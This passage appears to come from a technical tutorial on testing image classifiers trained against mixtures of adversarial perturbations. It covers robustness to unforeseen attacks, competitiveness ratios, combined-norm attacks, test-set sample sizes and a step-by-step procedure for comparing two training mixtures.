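For mixtures, the comparison has to cover every norm. In the paper's example, a network trained on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ does worse than an ℓ∞-trained network at every ℓ∞ budget, so the rule rejects it. Under AutoAttack at the usual budgets, the union-trained network has 35.5% accuracy against ℓ∞, compared with 66.5% for the ℓ∞-trained one. Against ℓ1, the union-trained network has 41.3% and the ℓ∞-trained one 9.1%, so the rejected network may well have the higher union accuracy.

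These ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that they don't faithfully test networks that mask gradients. The ensembles can supplement a gradient-free attack but not replace it.

### Perturbations absent from training

A mixture may protect only against the types of perturbation it contains. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark from six attacks that they advise against using in training: ℓ1, elastic deformation, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). An optimiser controls each attack. In the snow attack, for example, it adjusts the direction and brightness of the flakes. Light adversarial snow fools networks more often than heavy random snow.

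A network's score on each attack is the sum of its accuracies at six budgets, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training on that attack. If the two sums are 240 and 400, the score is 60. The table shows some results on 100 ImageNet classes, with budgets on the 0–255 scale. The last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
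|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 improved the score on ℓ∞ perturbations by 17 points but lowered the score on unforeseen perturbations by almost 5 points. Someone who tested only on ℓ∞ would have chosen the network that generalises worse.

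Kang and colleagues found that adding more attacks to training doesn't easily improve robustness to unforeseen attacks. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, found that the benefit depends on how closely the new attack resembles those used in training. Training a video classifier on a norm-bounded attack helped somewhat against another norm-bounded attack, but usually not against physical ones such as stickers and frames. Likewise, training on a physical attack helped somewhat against another physical attack, but usually not against norm-bounded ones. Training on both kinds made the classifier more broadly robust but reduced its accuracy on unperturbed videos.

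*Adversarial Frontiers* gives another example with the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed values. The network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ranked second of 20 against ℓ0 attacks, ahead of one of the two networks trained on ℓ0. But a network trained only on ℓ1 did almost as well, scoring 63.4 compared with 64.6 for the mixture on the paper's measure of robustness across budgets. The benefit may therefore come mostly from ℓ1, which also allows large changes to a few values.

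*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models on nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The choice of strengths affects that result, because a strong enough attack can defeat even a network trained on it.

Their competitiveness ratio allows for this by dividing a model's accuracy against each attack by the best accuracy that any model achieves against it:

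$$\mathrm{CR}_i=100\times\frac{\mathrm{Rob}_i}{\mathrm{Rob}_i^{\,\mathrm{best}}}$$

Suppose a classifier trained on a mixture has 40% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, where a specialist trained only on those attacks has 50%, and 15% against elastic deformations, where a specialist has 60%. The mixture then reaches 80% of the specialist's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but only 25% against elastic deformations. Better training could therefore help against elastic deformations, whereas the 15% accuracy alone might only mean that the attack is hard. In practice, the best achievable accuracy is estimated by adversarially training a specialist, so a poorly trained specialist makes the mixture look too good.

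### Attacks that combine types

Testing each perturbation type separately can miss an attacker who uses two on the same image. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Tramèr and Boneh described in the previous section, combining ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy almost 10 points below the union figure, while combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lowered it by only 3 points.

The first attack draws random rotations and shifts within a share β of the allowed range, runs an ℓ∞ attack on each result with a share 1 − β of the ℓ∞ budget, and keeps the result that is worst for the classifier. The second attack alternates between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 updates.

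This difference is expected for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 1.1, and the full ℓ∞ attack, the full ℓ1 attack and the worst shift each lower the score by 1, so none of them causes an error alone. Splitting the perturbation budget between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 still lowers a linear classifier's score by only 1.

The damage from a shift isn't proportional to its size. If the worst shift moves the strong feature to a neighbouring position, it needs only 2 of, say, 49 allowed positions, leaving 47/49 of the ℓ∞ budget. The combined damage is then 1 + 0.96, and the score falls to −0.86.

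Combining norms can still defeat a non-linear classifier. In the earlier example, the weak features had mean 0.02y, the ℓ∞ budget was 0.03 and the ℓ1 budget was 3, and a non-linear classifier got about 65% of inputs right against the union. An attacker who combines the norms can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to cancel the mean of every weak feature and a third of the ℓ1 budget to move the strong feature to 0. Inputs from both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can beat 50%. Deep networks are also non-linear, so a combined-norm attack is worth including in the test.

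### How many test images are enough?

For n test images and a true accuracy of a, the standard error from sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points when measured on 1,000 images and 0.5 points when measured on 10,000, so the 95% intervals are about ±3.1 and ±1.0 points. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard errors are 1.3 and 0.4 points.

When both networks face the same images, only those on which they disagree affect the difference. If exactly one network is right on a share d of the images, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/n):

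| Images on which the networks disagree | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

A one-point difference between two networks equals two standard errors when the number of test images is n = 4d/0.01², where d is the fraction of images on which the networks disagree. That is 4,000 images if they disagree on 10% and 8,000 if they disagree on 20%.

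Using the test set to choose the best of many mixtures biases the winner's score upward. If seven mixtures are equally good and each pair disagrees on 10% of 1,000 test images, the highest score will exceed the true accuracy by about one point on average, by luck alone. Choosing with separate validation images avoids this bias because the test images then play no part in the choice.

### A procedure for comparing two mixtures

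1. Before training, fix the test attacks, the budgets and the accuracy measure. Leave one perturbation type out of both mixtures, and choose one that the others don't already cover. Leaving ℓ2 out of a mixture with ℓ∞ and ℓ1, for example, would test very little at the usual budgets.
2. Set aside about 5,000 training images for validation, and don't touch the test set.
3. Give both mixtures the same number of gradient computations and the same number of tuning trials. With ten-step PGD, a batch of 32 images takes 192 gradient computations if half are perturbed and 352 if all are, so the half-perturbed mixture should train on 1.8 times as many batches.
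4. Train each mixture with at least five random seeds. Use the same five for both, so that each pair of runs starts from the same parameters.
5. Choose each run's checkpoint on the validation images by the measure from step 1.
6. Run every attack on the test set once, including a gradient-free attack, the left-out type and a combined attack. Save the result for each image.
7. Subtract one mixture's accuracy from the other's for each seed, and compare the average difference with its spread.

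If a perturbation type left out of training is used to help choose the mixture, the chosen mixture needs a final test on another type that was used for neither training nor selection.

As an example of step 7, suppose the differences in union accuracy for five seeds are 1.4, 0.3, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.9 points. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.64, so the standard error of the mean is 0.29. With five pairs, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or −0.1 to 1.5 points, so the two mixtures could still be equally good. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, two more pairs of runs would narrow the interval to 0.1 to 1.3 points. Running more seeds on the same test images doesn't remove the error from sampling those images, which is about 0.3 points for 10,000 images if the networks disagree on a tenth of them.
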